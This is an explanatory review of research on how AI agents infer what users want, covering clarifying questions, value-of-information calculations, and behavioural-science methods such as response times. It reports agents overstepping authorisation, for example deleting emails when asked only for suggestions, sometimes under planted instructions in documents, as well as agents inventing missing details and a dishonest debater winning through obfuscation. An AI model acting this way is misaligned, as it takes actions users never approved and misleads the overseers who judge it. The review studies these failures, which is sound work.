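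These ratings are expectations, and nobody tested whether the participants would actually spot the failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. They may have learned from experience what to look for, but the difference might also mean very little, because anyone who had a failure without noticing it would be counted as never having had it.

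### Going beyond what was asked

A benchmark avoids the problem of unnoticed failures because its designers can record everything an agent does. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. In the opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The deleted messages are only promotions and she loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

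The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. Each task has a list of completion criteria and a list of actions that would exceed the user's authority. The environment permits those actions, but an agent can always finish the task without them. Four models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

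Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and program to 26.6 per cent for the worst. Among completed runs, it was 19.1 per cent. More reasoning made no overall difference, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high, which suggests that too little thinking isn't the main cause. Thinking longer about a request won't necessarily supply a fact about the user that the model lacks.

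Every task contains some pressure to overstep. The pressure can be malicious, such as orders planted in a document, or ordinary, such as a vague instruction, a phrase with two readings, an old instruction that no longer applies, or an urgent item next to the one the user mentioned. In 87 pairs of tasks matched except for the kind of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 per cent under malicious pressure. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, though the difference was not statistically significant for GLM 5.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what a user asked for.

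The benchmark comes closer to measuring misreading than disobedience, because the researchers checked that nothing the agent could see spelled out the forbidden action. The agent had to infer the limit from the request and the situation. But the 23.5 per cent isn't a rate of misreading, because one of the ordinary pressures is an approved procedure that takes more steps than an unauthorised short cut, and an agent that takes the short cut may have understood the request. The published rates don't separate this pressure from the other ordinary ones. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0 per cent of runs against 21.6 per cent, which is consistent with many of the errors being wrong guesses.

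Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go too far in one of them. That seems too strong, because they designed every task to provoke overstepping, and many ordinary requests would not. On the other hand, the score counts only the actions on each task's list, so it would miss any overstepping the designers hadn't anticipated. The runs were also short, at five minutes and 35 turns, and longer jobs give an agent more chances to overstep.

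A human and a language model judging the same run can disagree about what a request covers. In one task, a performer asks an AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent. It sends the dates along with the venues, the cities, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human checker thought this went beyond the request, while the language model that scored the runs classed the additions as harmless context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs in the check. Most booking agents would want to know the city, but neither judge had information about whether the performer would mind sharing the extra details.

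The benchmark settles such questions with a simulated user who has a fixed intent and refuses any action on the forbidden list. Real people are less consistent. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group could write standing rules in advance, and mostly wrote rules requiring the agent to ask. In that group, 148 of the excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them after the participant was asked and said yes. Some participants were probably approving requests without much thought, and it wasn't their own money or email. Others may have been glad of the extra help. We can't tell which from the approvals alone.

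## When a system should ask, and what

The grocery app that took the shopper's silence about nuts as evidence could have asked her instead. But she would soon stop using an app that asked about nuts, price, quantity and brand every time she wanted a snack. In the 1960s decision theorists developed a way to weigh the benefit of a question against the trouble it causes. They called the benefit the value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the decision that follows.

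An assistant choosing between two readings of a request should ask which one is meant if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by how much worse a wrong guess would be than a right one, is greater than the burden of asking.

### The value of a question

Suppose the more likely reading has a probability of 0.7. Getting the task right earns 10 points, getting it wrong loses 20, and asking a question loses 1 for the user's time. If the assistant acts on the more likely reading, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks and the user answers correctly, it scores 10 − 1 = 9.

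Users sometimes answer carelessly or misunderstand the question. If their answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, asking yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 points, which is still better than acting. Asking is worthwhile only if answers are right more than about 73 per cent of the time.

If mistakes do little harm, the assistant should act without asking. When a wrong guess still earns 5 points and asking a question loses 2, acting earns an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 points and asking earns 10 − 2 = 8. The assistant was 70 per cent confident in both cases, so a fixed rule such as "ask when you are less than 80 per cent sure" would get one of them wrong.

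Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the general rule for a language model that can choose among several questions:

net value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(beliefs after that answer) − V(beliefs now) − cost

Here V is the expected value of the best action available under a given set of beliefs, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The model estimates all the probabilities itself by simulating how the user might reply. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

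The researchers tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight for a traveller and shopping from vague requests. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative.

The question that removes the most uncertainty isn't always the most valuable one to ask. Suppose the app assigns equal probabilities to the shopper wanting salted or sweet snacks, and a wrong guess loses 1 point. It also assigns a 5 per cent probability to her wanting no nuts, and a wrong guess about that loses 100 points because somebody might have an allergic reaction. Asking about flavour would remove more uncertainty (1 bit, the amount in a coin toss, against 0.29 bits). But it would save an expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, while asking about nuts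 would save 0.05 × 100 = 5. If asking a question loses 1 point, the app should ask about nuts and guess the flavour.

This depends on the app starting with a sensible estimate. When it wrongly read meaning into her silence, it lowered the probability that she wanted no nuts to 0.006. The question would then be worth only 0.6 points, and the app wouldn't ask it. A wrong model of the person can therefore cause a system to guess badly and keep it from checking the guess.

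*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on the value of the questions they ask. An agent has to draw up a plan, but some of the facts it needs are known only to a human operator. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learned a given fact, so nobody has to rely on their own judgment to decide whether a question was worth asking.

### Whether models ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they only had to say whether each question was ambiguous.

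GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When it had to answer them, it asked for clarification on 0.3 per cent of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9 per cent. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, and so teaches models to hide their doubts.

When the researchers gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, eight of the ten asked for clarification on ambiguous questions even less often, and the other two didn't change. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell to 2.4 per cent. The passages made answers more accurate, but they can't show which version of *Annie* a person means. Su and Cardie think models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable.

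The headline figure may overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also called 52 per cent of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of its success came from applying that label often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on clear questions slightly more often than on ambiguous ones. A wrong answer about a film is also easy to correct, so in many of these cases a direct answer may have been better than a question.

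Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have much more reason to ask. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent may browse and read for half an hour before the user finds out that it misunderstood the request.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an agent's report had disappointed them. In 176 pairs of first and final wordings, the first often left out the scope of the question (45 per cent), the right technical term (37 per cent) or a preference about the answer (33 per cent). Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave three agents both versions. The table shows how removing as much of this information as possible affected scores on one benchmark, ResearchQA. The scores measure how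 well a report met a checklist written for the full question.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Score on full question | Score on vague question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.840 | 0.334 |

The reports still looked well researched. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly. One question was about using a nebulised drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who didn't know the field could easily miss the change of subject.

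The newest models ask more often, but not necessarily about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Across all the models, only 24 per cent of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated.

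In real coding work, asking seems to be more common. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic found that its agent Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That doesn't show whether it asks the right questions, and it may still guess in cases where it should stop and ask.

Other benchmarks have produced results similar to Su and Cardie's. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier work in which ten models asked too few questions, increasingly so as conversations went on. In the work it summarises, agents also made up missing details for a software tool instead of asking for them. Telling a model to look out for ambiguity helps somewhat. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), such an instruction raised the average accuracy of ten models from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent. One of the models, Qwen3.6-Max, rarely detected when it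 needed to ask. It normally asked only 0.07 questions per task, though nearly all of them were good.

Agents also differ in how quickly they get the facts they need. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, removed goals, constraints or precise terms from 750 programming problems to make 2,250 ambiguous tasks. GPT5-Coder took an average of 1.49 turns of conversation to recover a missing constraint, and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.40. These averages exclude constraints that the agent never recovered.

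### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask, because a question is not yet an answer and earns nothing by itself. One remedy is to reward the model for what it learns. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of an agent. Its reward is

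R = mean log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − mean log P(goal | conversation)

The goal is a written description of what the simulated user wants, and P is the probability that the clarifier gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in it. If the typical probability of a token rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after the user's answer, the reward is ln(0.5 / 0.25), or 0.69. Not asking leaves the probability unchanged, so the reward is zero. A pointless question can make the reward negative, because irrelevant text may make the goal harder to predict.

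If the simulated user revealed everything when asked "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would learn to ask nothing else. Deng and colleagues therefore use a strict simulated user that gives information only when asked a specific, relevant question.

The researchers tested the clarifier with five different agents on retail and airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with the clarifier asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, from 23.6 to 23.0 per cent. When the researchers varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell.

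The gains from clarification are modest, and there were only 50 airline tasks. One agent succeeded on 15.4 per cent of tasks without clarification and 17.8 per cent with it. Even when it received the user's full goal at the start, it succeeded on only 18 per cent, so misunderstanding explains just a small part of the failures.

A reward for information can improve the questions a model asks, but it gives no signal when the model never asks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add a second reward that depends on whether the request was really ambiguous:

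| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

One way to judge a clarifying question is to compare the probability a reference model assigns to the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers two years. When asked "Could you provide more context?", the user just repeats the request, and the model answers incorrectly. When asked "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year, and the model answers correctly.

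They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, then repeated the training without each reward in turn. Trained with both rewards, the model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous questions. Without the reward for asking at the right time, it did so on only 17 per cent. Without the reward for informative questions, it still did so on 76 per cent, but the accuracy of its answers after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.700 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference model used to score the questions also had to stay fixed. When the model in training scored its own questions, it asked for clarification on only 23 per cent of ambiguous questions.

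The fully trained model also asked for clarification on 26 per cent of clear questions. Only about 16 per cent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three out of five of the model's requests for clarification would concern something that was already clear. Many real requests are clear enough too, and a model that asks needlessly this often could be tiresome to use. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asks for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and decides correctly whether to ask 84 per cent of the time.

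The user also has to be able to answer the question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software bug reports and found that a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Details of the error, such as the message it produced, seemed to matter most, although the ranking was uncertain. They then looked at which questions a person who reports a bug could answer. Users can respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying it from the screen, but they may never have seen the code they would need to understand to answer "What is the middleware execution order?"

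They used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters. Training rewarded questions that the report doesn't already answer, that are specific to the bug, that the user can answer, and that concern the kinds of information linked to success, with equal weight on each criterion. A simulated user replied with information from the original report, and a separate agent then tried to fix the bug.

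| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

The two models' success rates are practically the same, since the 1.2-point difference is three bugs out of 250. CLARITI's advantage is that it needed 41 per cent fewer questions. It asked about the error itself in 26 per cent of its questions, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.

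When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4 per cent, hardly better than not asking. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. Their figures make this less certain, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 per cent. The reward may have improved the questions in some other way. Even the best version asked mostly questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. A real user might know either more or less than the original report contains.

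### Assumptions, drafts and reversible steps

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can state its assumption and carry on, show a draft, or take a step that the user can undo, instead of asking first or guessing silently. It can then learn from the user's correction.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. Answering a question always takes the user some effort, whereas the user has to make a correction only if the assistant guesses wrong.

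In the first worked example, a right result earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 20. Suppose that having to correct the assistant takes away 2 points. A draft does no harm until it is used. A stated assumption is easier to overlook, so suppose the user catches only half of the wrong assumptions.

| What the assistant does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Acts on the likelier reading without saying so | 1 |
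| States the assumption and finishes the job | 5.2 |
| Asks first | 9 |
| Shows a draft, and the user catches every error | 9.4 |

Drafting is better here because its expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, less than the 1 point always lost by asking. If a correction lost more than about 3.3 points, asking would be better. It therefore usually makes sense for a system to draft a one-paragraph email right away, but to ask before starting a research report that takes half an hour to produce and nearly as long to check.

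When simulated users could easily correct its answers, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant often concluded that a question would add nothing. In a separate test on household tasks, where it had to ask any questions beforehand, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask, with only about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked less as their reasoning effort increased, whether or not a question would have helped.

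The evidence on stated assumptions is harder to interpret. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, research agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because the agents probably noticed the gap in the questions where it was largest, and those were the hardest to answer well. The scores also cover only the first report, so they miss the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see what went wrong and ask again.

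Reversible steps make errors less harmful. An email agent that moves messages to a folder instead of deleting them can guess more often and ask only before it deletes anything. A cautious choice can have the same effect. If a nut-free selection is only 1 point worse for shoppers who like nuts, sending one to everybody loses 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points on average, slightly less than asking about nuts would.

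All of these methods rely on the user to notice errors. People who supervise agents often approve actions that go beyond the task, as Yan's participants did, and they may approve flawed drafts too. A draft also acts as a default. Someone who would have chosen a different plan from scratch may keep the one she is shown, and the system will then record her agreement as a preference.

### When users don't know the answer

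Nearly all of this research uses simulated users, usually language models given the user's goal in their instructions. Luo and colleagues' simulated user has a fixed list of hidden intentions, and Li, Wu and Meng say theirs is cooperative and always knows the true intent. Such a user can answer any relevant question correctly, so these studies probably make asking look more useful than it would be with people.

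Simulated users give unreliable answers when their instructions don't cover the question. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 per cent of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one task the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed.

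Real people also give answers like this, for better reasons. Wen and colleagues note that people often turn to a research agent before they have a clear idea of what they need, or before they know the field well enough to describe it. Someone who has just heard of a disease can't say which subtype she is interested in. A short overview of the options may help her more than a question, because it gives her what she needs to form an answer.

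Answers can have the same biases as choices. The gamblers who chose one bet but set a higher price on the other would have given a system opposite answers to two reasonable questions. Asking again would help with a user who makes random errors, like the one who is right 80 per cent of the time, but not with a user who has a consistent bias.

The timing of a question can therefore matter as much as its content. If temptation affects the shopper's answers as it does her choices, a request for chocolate with the bar in view is weak evidence of what she really prefers. The same request is much stronger evidence when she is planning next week's order, so an app that can ask her only once should ask then.

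## Methods from behavioural science for recovering preferences

An app that asks the shopper what she wants while she plans next week's order already relies on behavioural science, because experiments like the Amsterdam snack study give reason to think the timing matters. Economists and psychologists have also developed methods for inferring preferences from choices known to be unreliable. These methods combine the record of choices with other information, such as how a choice was framed, how it turned out, how long the person took to decide or what she said afterwards. They still need assumptions, but often narrower ones than noisy rationality.

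In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, called for this kind of help in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that any system trained on human judgements depends on how people judge, and that researchers could study this before capable models existed by having people play the part of the AI. They mainly had in mind debates between two debaters with a human judge. OpenAI ran such debates, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so tangled that the honest one couldn't locate the flaw. This work influenced later research on debate but did little for inferring preferences. Survey researchers have since examined RLHF as a kind of questionnaire, and economists have supplied most of the methods for recovering preferences. None of this amounts to a finished tool. Ho and Griffiths write that engineers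 often ask them for the latest model of human behaviour, ready to plug in, and they have to reply that no such model exists.

### Choices made in different frames

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) record what a person picks from each set of options in each frame, without asking what she wants deep down. They count x as better than y only if she never picks y when x is available.

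Suppose the grocery app has offered the shopper every combination of fruit, chocolate and crackers, both for next week's delivery and for eating now.

| On offer | Her choice for next week | Her choice for now |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, chocolate | Fruit | Chocolate |
| Chocolate, crackers | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Fruit, crackers | Crackers | Fruit |
| All three | Fruit | Chocolate |

The rule ranks chocolate above crackers, because she never took crackers when she could have had chocolate. It doesn't rank fruit against either. She took fruit over chocolate when ordering ahead and chocolate over fruit on the spot, and she once took crackers over fruit. The ranking is incomplete, but it still implies that the app shouldn't send crackers while chocolate is in stock.

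Now suppose the app had wrongly marked fruit as sold out when she picked the crackers. She would have been mistaken about her options, so Bernheim and Rangel would drop that choice. In the remaining choices, she never picks crackers when fruit is available, so fruit ranks above crackers too. Dropping a choice can add comparisons to the ranking but never removes any.

Their example of an error is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. His behaviour doesn't show that he wants to be run over. They count a choice as a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation and conflicts with what the person chooses in sound situations. The evidence that a situation is suspect must come from something other than the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew, her own statement that she misread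 something, or a brain scan.

The order of fruit and chocolate is harder to settle. Ignoring all her choices for now would put fruit first, and ignoring all her choices for next week would put chocolate first. Bernheim and Rangel mention an argument for each. A person ordering ahead is away from temptation, but she may also appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of her. They think choices alone can't resolve this. Asking the shopper which of her two choices should count doesn't help either, because she would have to answer before the moment of temptation, so her answer would be another choice made in advance. An app that asks its clarifying questions when she is planning ahead has the same problem.

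They do take a position on addiction. In earlier work, they cited evidence that after repeated drug use, seeing reminders of the drug causes a brain system that predicts rewards to malfunction, and they argued for excluding choices made at those times. Excluding the shopper's afternoon chocolate on the same grounds would require similar evidence about chocolate.

An analyst also has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as a frame but hunger as part of the outcome, since eating an apple when hungry is a different experience from eating one when full. On that view, someone who wants crisps when hungry and fruit when full has not contradicted herself.

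Their rule has two properties a designer would want. Its ranking never runs in a circle, so nobody can lead the person through a series of "improvements" back to where she began. It also settles more comparisons than any other rule that never overrules a choice the analyst has kept. But it may settle very few if the person's choices conflict often. Ghafouri and colleagues propose something similar for the ratings used in RLHF. They would sort ratings into genuine preferences, preferences the rater constructs on the spot, artefacts of the question, and answers with no opinion behind them, and handle each type by a separate rule.

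### Measuring temptation

Bernheim and Rangel's rule can detect a conflict between choices, but it doesn't measure how much of a person's behaviour comes from temptation. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated this for social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022), using an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for three weeks. They gave others an app for setting their own daily limits, which took effect the next day.

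The payments show how strongly use responds to money, and the limits show how much less people want their future selves to use. Suppose that paying people $1 for each hour they give up cuts their use by 30 minutes a day, and that self-set limits cut it by 15 minutes. Temptation then raises use by about as much as a subsidy of 50 cents an hour would. (The real model is more complicated, because it also covers habits and people's mistaken forecasts of their own use.)

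Participants set limits without being paid to, and the limits cut use by about 16 per cent. People who had received payments continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This estimate is higher than the direct effect of the limits partly because giving in to temptation also builds a habit that increases later use.

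This is better evidence than a list of known biases, because the researchers assigned the treatments at random and measured the size of the effect in the people concerned. But they still had to assume that the limit a person sets reflects her real interests better than her later scrolling past it.

### Testing for mistaken predictions

Researchers can detect some mistakes from their outcomes. A New York City judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will come back to court. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when a researcher can tell that the judge predicted badly. The researcher doesn't know how much the judge minds locking people up or what she noticed in the courtroom, and never finds out whether the people she detained would have come back.

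Rambachan proves that without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions is consistent with some combination of values and private information. Mindermann and Armstrong proved a similar result about planners and rewards. Rambachan then adds two assumptions. The first is that certain facts, such as a defendant's history of missing court, affect the judge's prediction but not her values. The second is that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the results of lenient judges put a limit on how risky a strict judge's detainees could have been.

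Suppose a strict judge releases half of the defendants who have clean records, and 8 per cent of those she releases miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 per cent of a similar group, and 10 per cent of them miss court. Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have missed court, the rate for the whole group would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 per cent. So at most (19 − 0.5 × 8) / 0.5 = 30 per cent of the defendants the strict judge detained would have missed court. Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants who have bad records but are otherwise similar, and 40 per cent of them miss court. She is then releasing riskier people than the ones she detains, which can't be explained by how harmful she thinks detention is.

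By this kind of test, at least 20 per cent of the city's judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges reacted too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. Rambachan estimated that replacing them with an algorithm only in the cases where they made mistakes would never worsen results and would improve them by up to 20 per cent. Replacing them in all cases could make results up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates.

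The finding is reliable only if the assumption about values is correct. If a judge thinks that a defendant's record should count for its own sake, the test can misclassify her view as an error. The method also needs data on outcomes. A hospital could use it on radiologists, since later records often show whether a patient had a tumour, and developers could then leave the mistaken diagnoses out of their training data. It would not work on grocery orders, because no later record shows whether chocolate was the right choice.

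### What a fast choice reveals

People usually decide quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when the two are close. Psychologists have described this since the 1970s with the drift-diffusion model. The person starts out undecided, and evidence about the options builds up over time. It drifts towards the option she prefers but also wanders at random. She chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold on one side or the other. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the two formulas that matter:

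P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here v is how much more she wants A than B, and a is the threshold, the amount of evidence she needs before she commits. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. When v is 0, the average time is a².

The first formula is noisy rationality with β = 2a. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of a and v, so an observer can't tell a careful person with a mild preference from a hasty person with a strong one. Decision times help separate the two people, because the careful one takes longer.

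The next table uses β = 1 and a time unit that makes a decision between equally good options take five seconds on average. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives formulas for how precisely each kind of data measures a preference. The last column applies these formulas to one comparison that a person repeats many times.

| How much more she wants A | Chance that she picks A | Average decision time | Choices without times that are worth one choice with its time |
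|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 seconds | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.6 seconds | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.0 seconds | 15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.0 second | 1,100 |

The time a person takes to choose provides most of the information when the preference is strong, but adds almost nothing when the choice is close. A hundred choices would hardly distinguish a gap in value of 5 from a gap of 10, because she would pick the better option nearly every time either way, but she would take twice as long over the smaller gap. Online shops face this problem constantly, since customers skip almost everything they see. A quick skip suggests real dislike, while a slow one suggests that the customer was tempted.

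The numbers in the table are right only if the model is right. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) make a much weaker assumption, that people choose faster when the difference in value is larger at that moment, and reach a weaker conclusion. They begin with an example of how choices can mislead. Someone chooses repeatedly between a sure payment of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of 20, and her appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, but she sometimes prefers the gamble by a lot, so on average the gamble is worth slightly more to her. An observer who assumes symmetrical errors would wrongly infer that she values the sure payment more.

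Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the observer can avoid this by checking how long each choice took. If she has chosen x at least as often as y by every deadline, then x is worth at least as much to her on average, whatever shape the errors take. Suppose the shopper picks chocolate 60 times and fruit 40 times. If chocolate leads by 15 to 5 among the choices she made within two seconds, and stays ahead at every later deadline, she prefers chocolate. If fruit leads by 20 to 5 among those quick choices, the test is inconclusive, because she may prefer fruit less often but more strongly. If one of the usual models, noisy rationality or drift-diffusion, produced the data, the test identifies every preference correctly.

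### Response times in AI training

Since 2024 researchers have tried to use these results in preference learning, mostly in simulation. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* estimates the strength of a person's preference by dividing her average choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) by her average decision time. In simulations based on three sets of real choices, a system that used decision times was consistently better at finding a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. Sawarni and colleagues also found a clear improvement using about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the times, so their results show only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

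Response times might also correct for the way pooled ratings underweight strong preferences. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A by 1 point, and 30 per cent prefer B by 5. On average, people prefer B by 0.8 points. But with β at 1, A wins 51 per cent of the comparisons, so an ordinary reward model scores A higher. The raters who prefer B decide in about two seconds, while the others take more than twice as long, so the times show which group has the stronger preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices combined with response times can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that response times let a reward model adapt to new people in cases where their choices alone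 would not.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Its estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to the group's average preference, where 1 is a perfect match, while estimates from choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994. The gain was small, and choices alone already gave a nearly perfect match. The method also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a rater who rushes to finish a shift would appear to have strong preferences.

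Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, guard against this by comparing times only within one rater's work. With simulated times, their method matched the standard one using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. They found no benefit from real times in a dataset where 227 people had compared language-model answers, and suspect this is because the raters also had to explain and grade their choices, which stretched the recorded times. Agreement between raters was a better sign of a strong preference, and using it raised the score on a standard test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points. Asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

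How strongly raters say they prefer an answer may still help in deciding which ratings to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. "Slightly better" ratings were the least consistent, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records raters' eye movements as they read the two answers. This might help to distinguish a rater who is torn from one who is still reading, though it requires much more equipment than timing responses.

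Even if choices were timed perfectly, a larger problem would remain, because a fast choice is evidence of a strong expressed preference, which may not be a reflective one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the relation between speed and error. If the shopper grabs the chocolate in half a second, the formula gives chocolate a very high value, and it gives an even higher value if she taps "repeat last order" without looking.

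### Comparing automatic, deliberate and stated preferences

Another approach treats speed as a sign that a choice may not reflect a person's considered preferences. In the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and colleagues describe in their account of the inversion problem, Amanda Agan and colleagues found a bias towards users' own groups in the news feed but not in the friend suggestions. If people's considered preferences are the same in both places, the difference between the two results estimates how much bias the feed has learned from automatic behaviour.

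The method needs no surveys or payments, and any platform with one feature that people use quickly and another that they use more slowly could try it. But adding a friend is public and lasting, so people may behave better than usual when they do it. A developer of coding assistants could similarly compare the suggestions that programmers accept with one keystroke with those they keep after reviewing the code.

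Recommender systems can also use surveys. For years, YouTube has asked a sample of viewers to rate videos they have watched, from one to five stars. According to a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, then one of its engineering heads, the company counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings the others would have given and uses the predictions in its recommendations.

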